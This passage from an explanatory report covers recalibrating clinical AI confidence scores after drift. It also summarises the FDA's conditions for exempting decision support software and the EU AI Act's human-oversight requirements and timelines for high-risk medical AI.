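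If only the confidence scale has drifted, refitting the intercept or slope may be enough, but the developer has to retrain the model if it now ranks patients poorly. Staff should fit any correction on recent cases, using the audit weights, and test it on other recent cases. They should then choose the deferral threshold again, because the correction may change how many cases go to review.

### What regulators expect

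In the United States, decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as symptoms and test results, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on it. The FDA explains these conditions in non-binding guidance from 2022, which it revised twice in January 2026, the second time on January 29. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the first revision. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Software meant to replace the professional's judgment does not qualify either, so a system that lets a model answer without human review when it is confident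 would probably count as a device. For exempt software, the FDA recommends that the output point out missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. MedBayes-Lite's confidence score did not flag altered numbers.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, among other duties (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, detect unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. The rules start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Commission,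 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Those products include medical devices (Shumaker, *Client Alert*). The August 2028 date is a year later than originally planned (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), and the Commission must still adopt further rules on which of these products count as high-risk.
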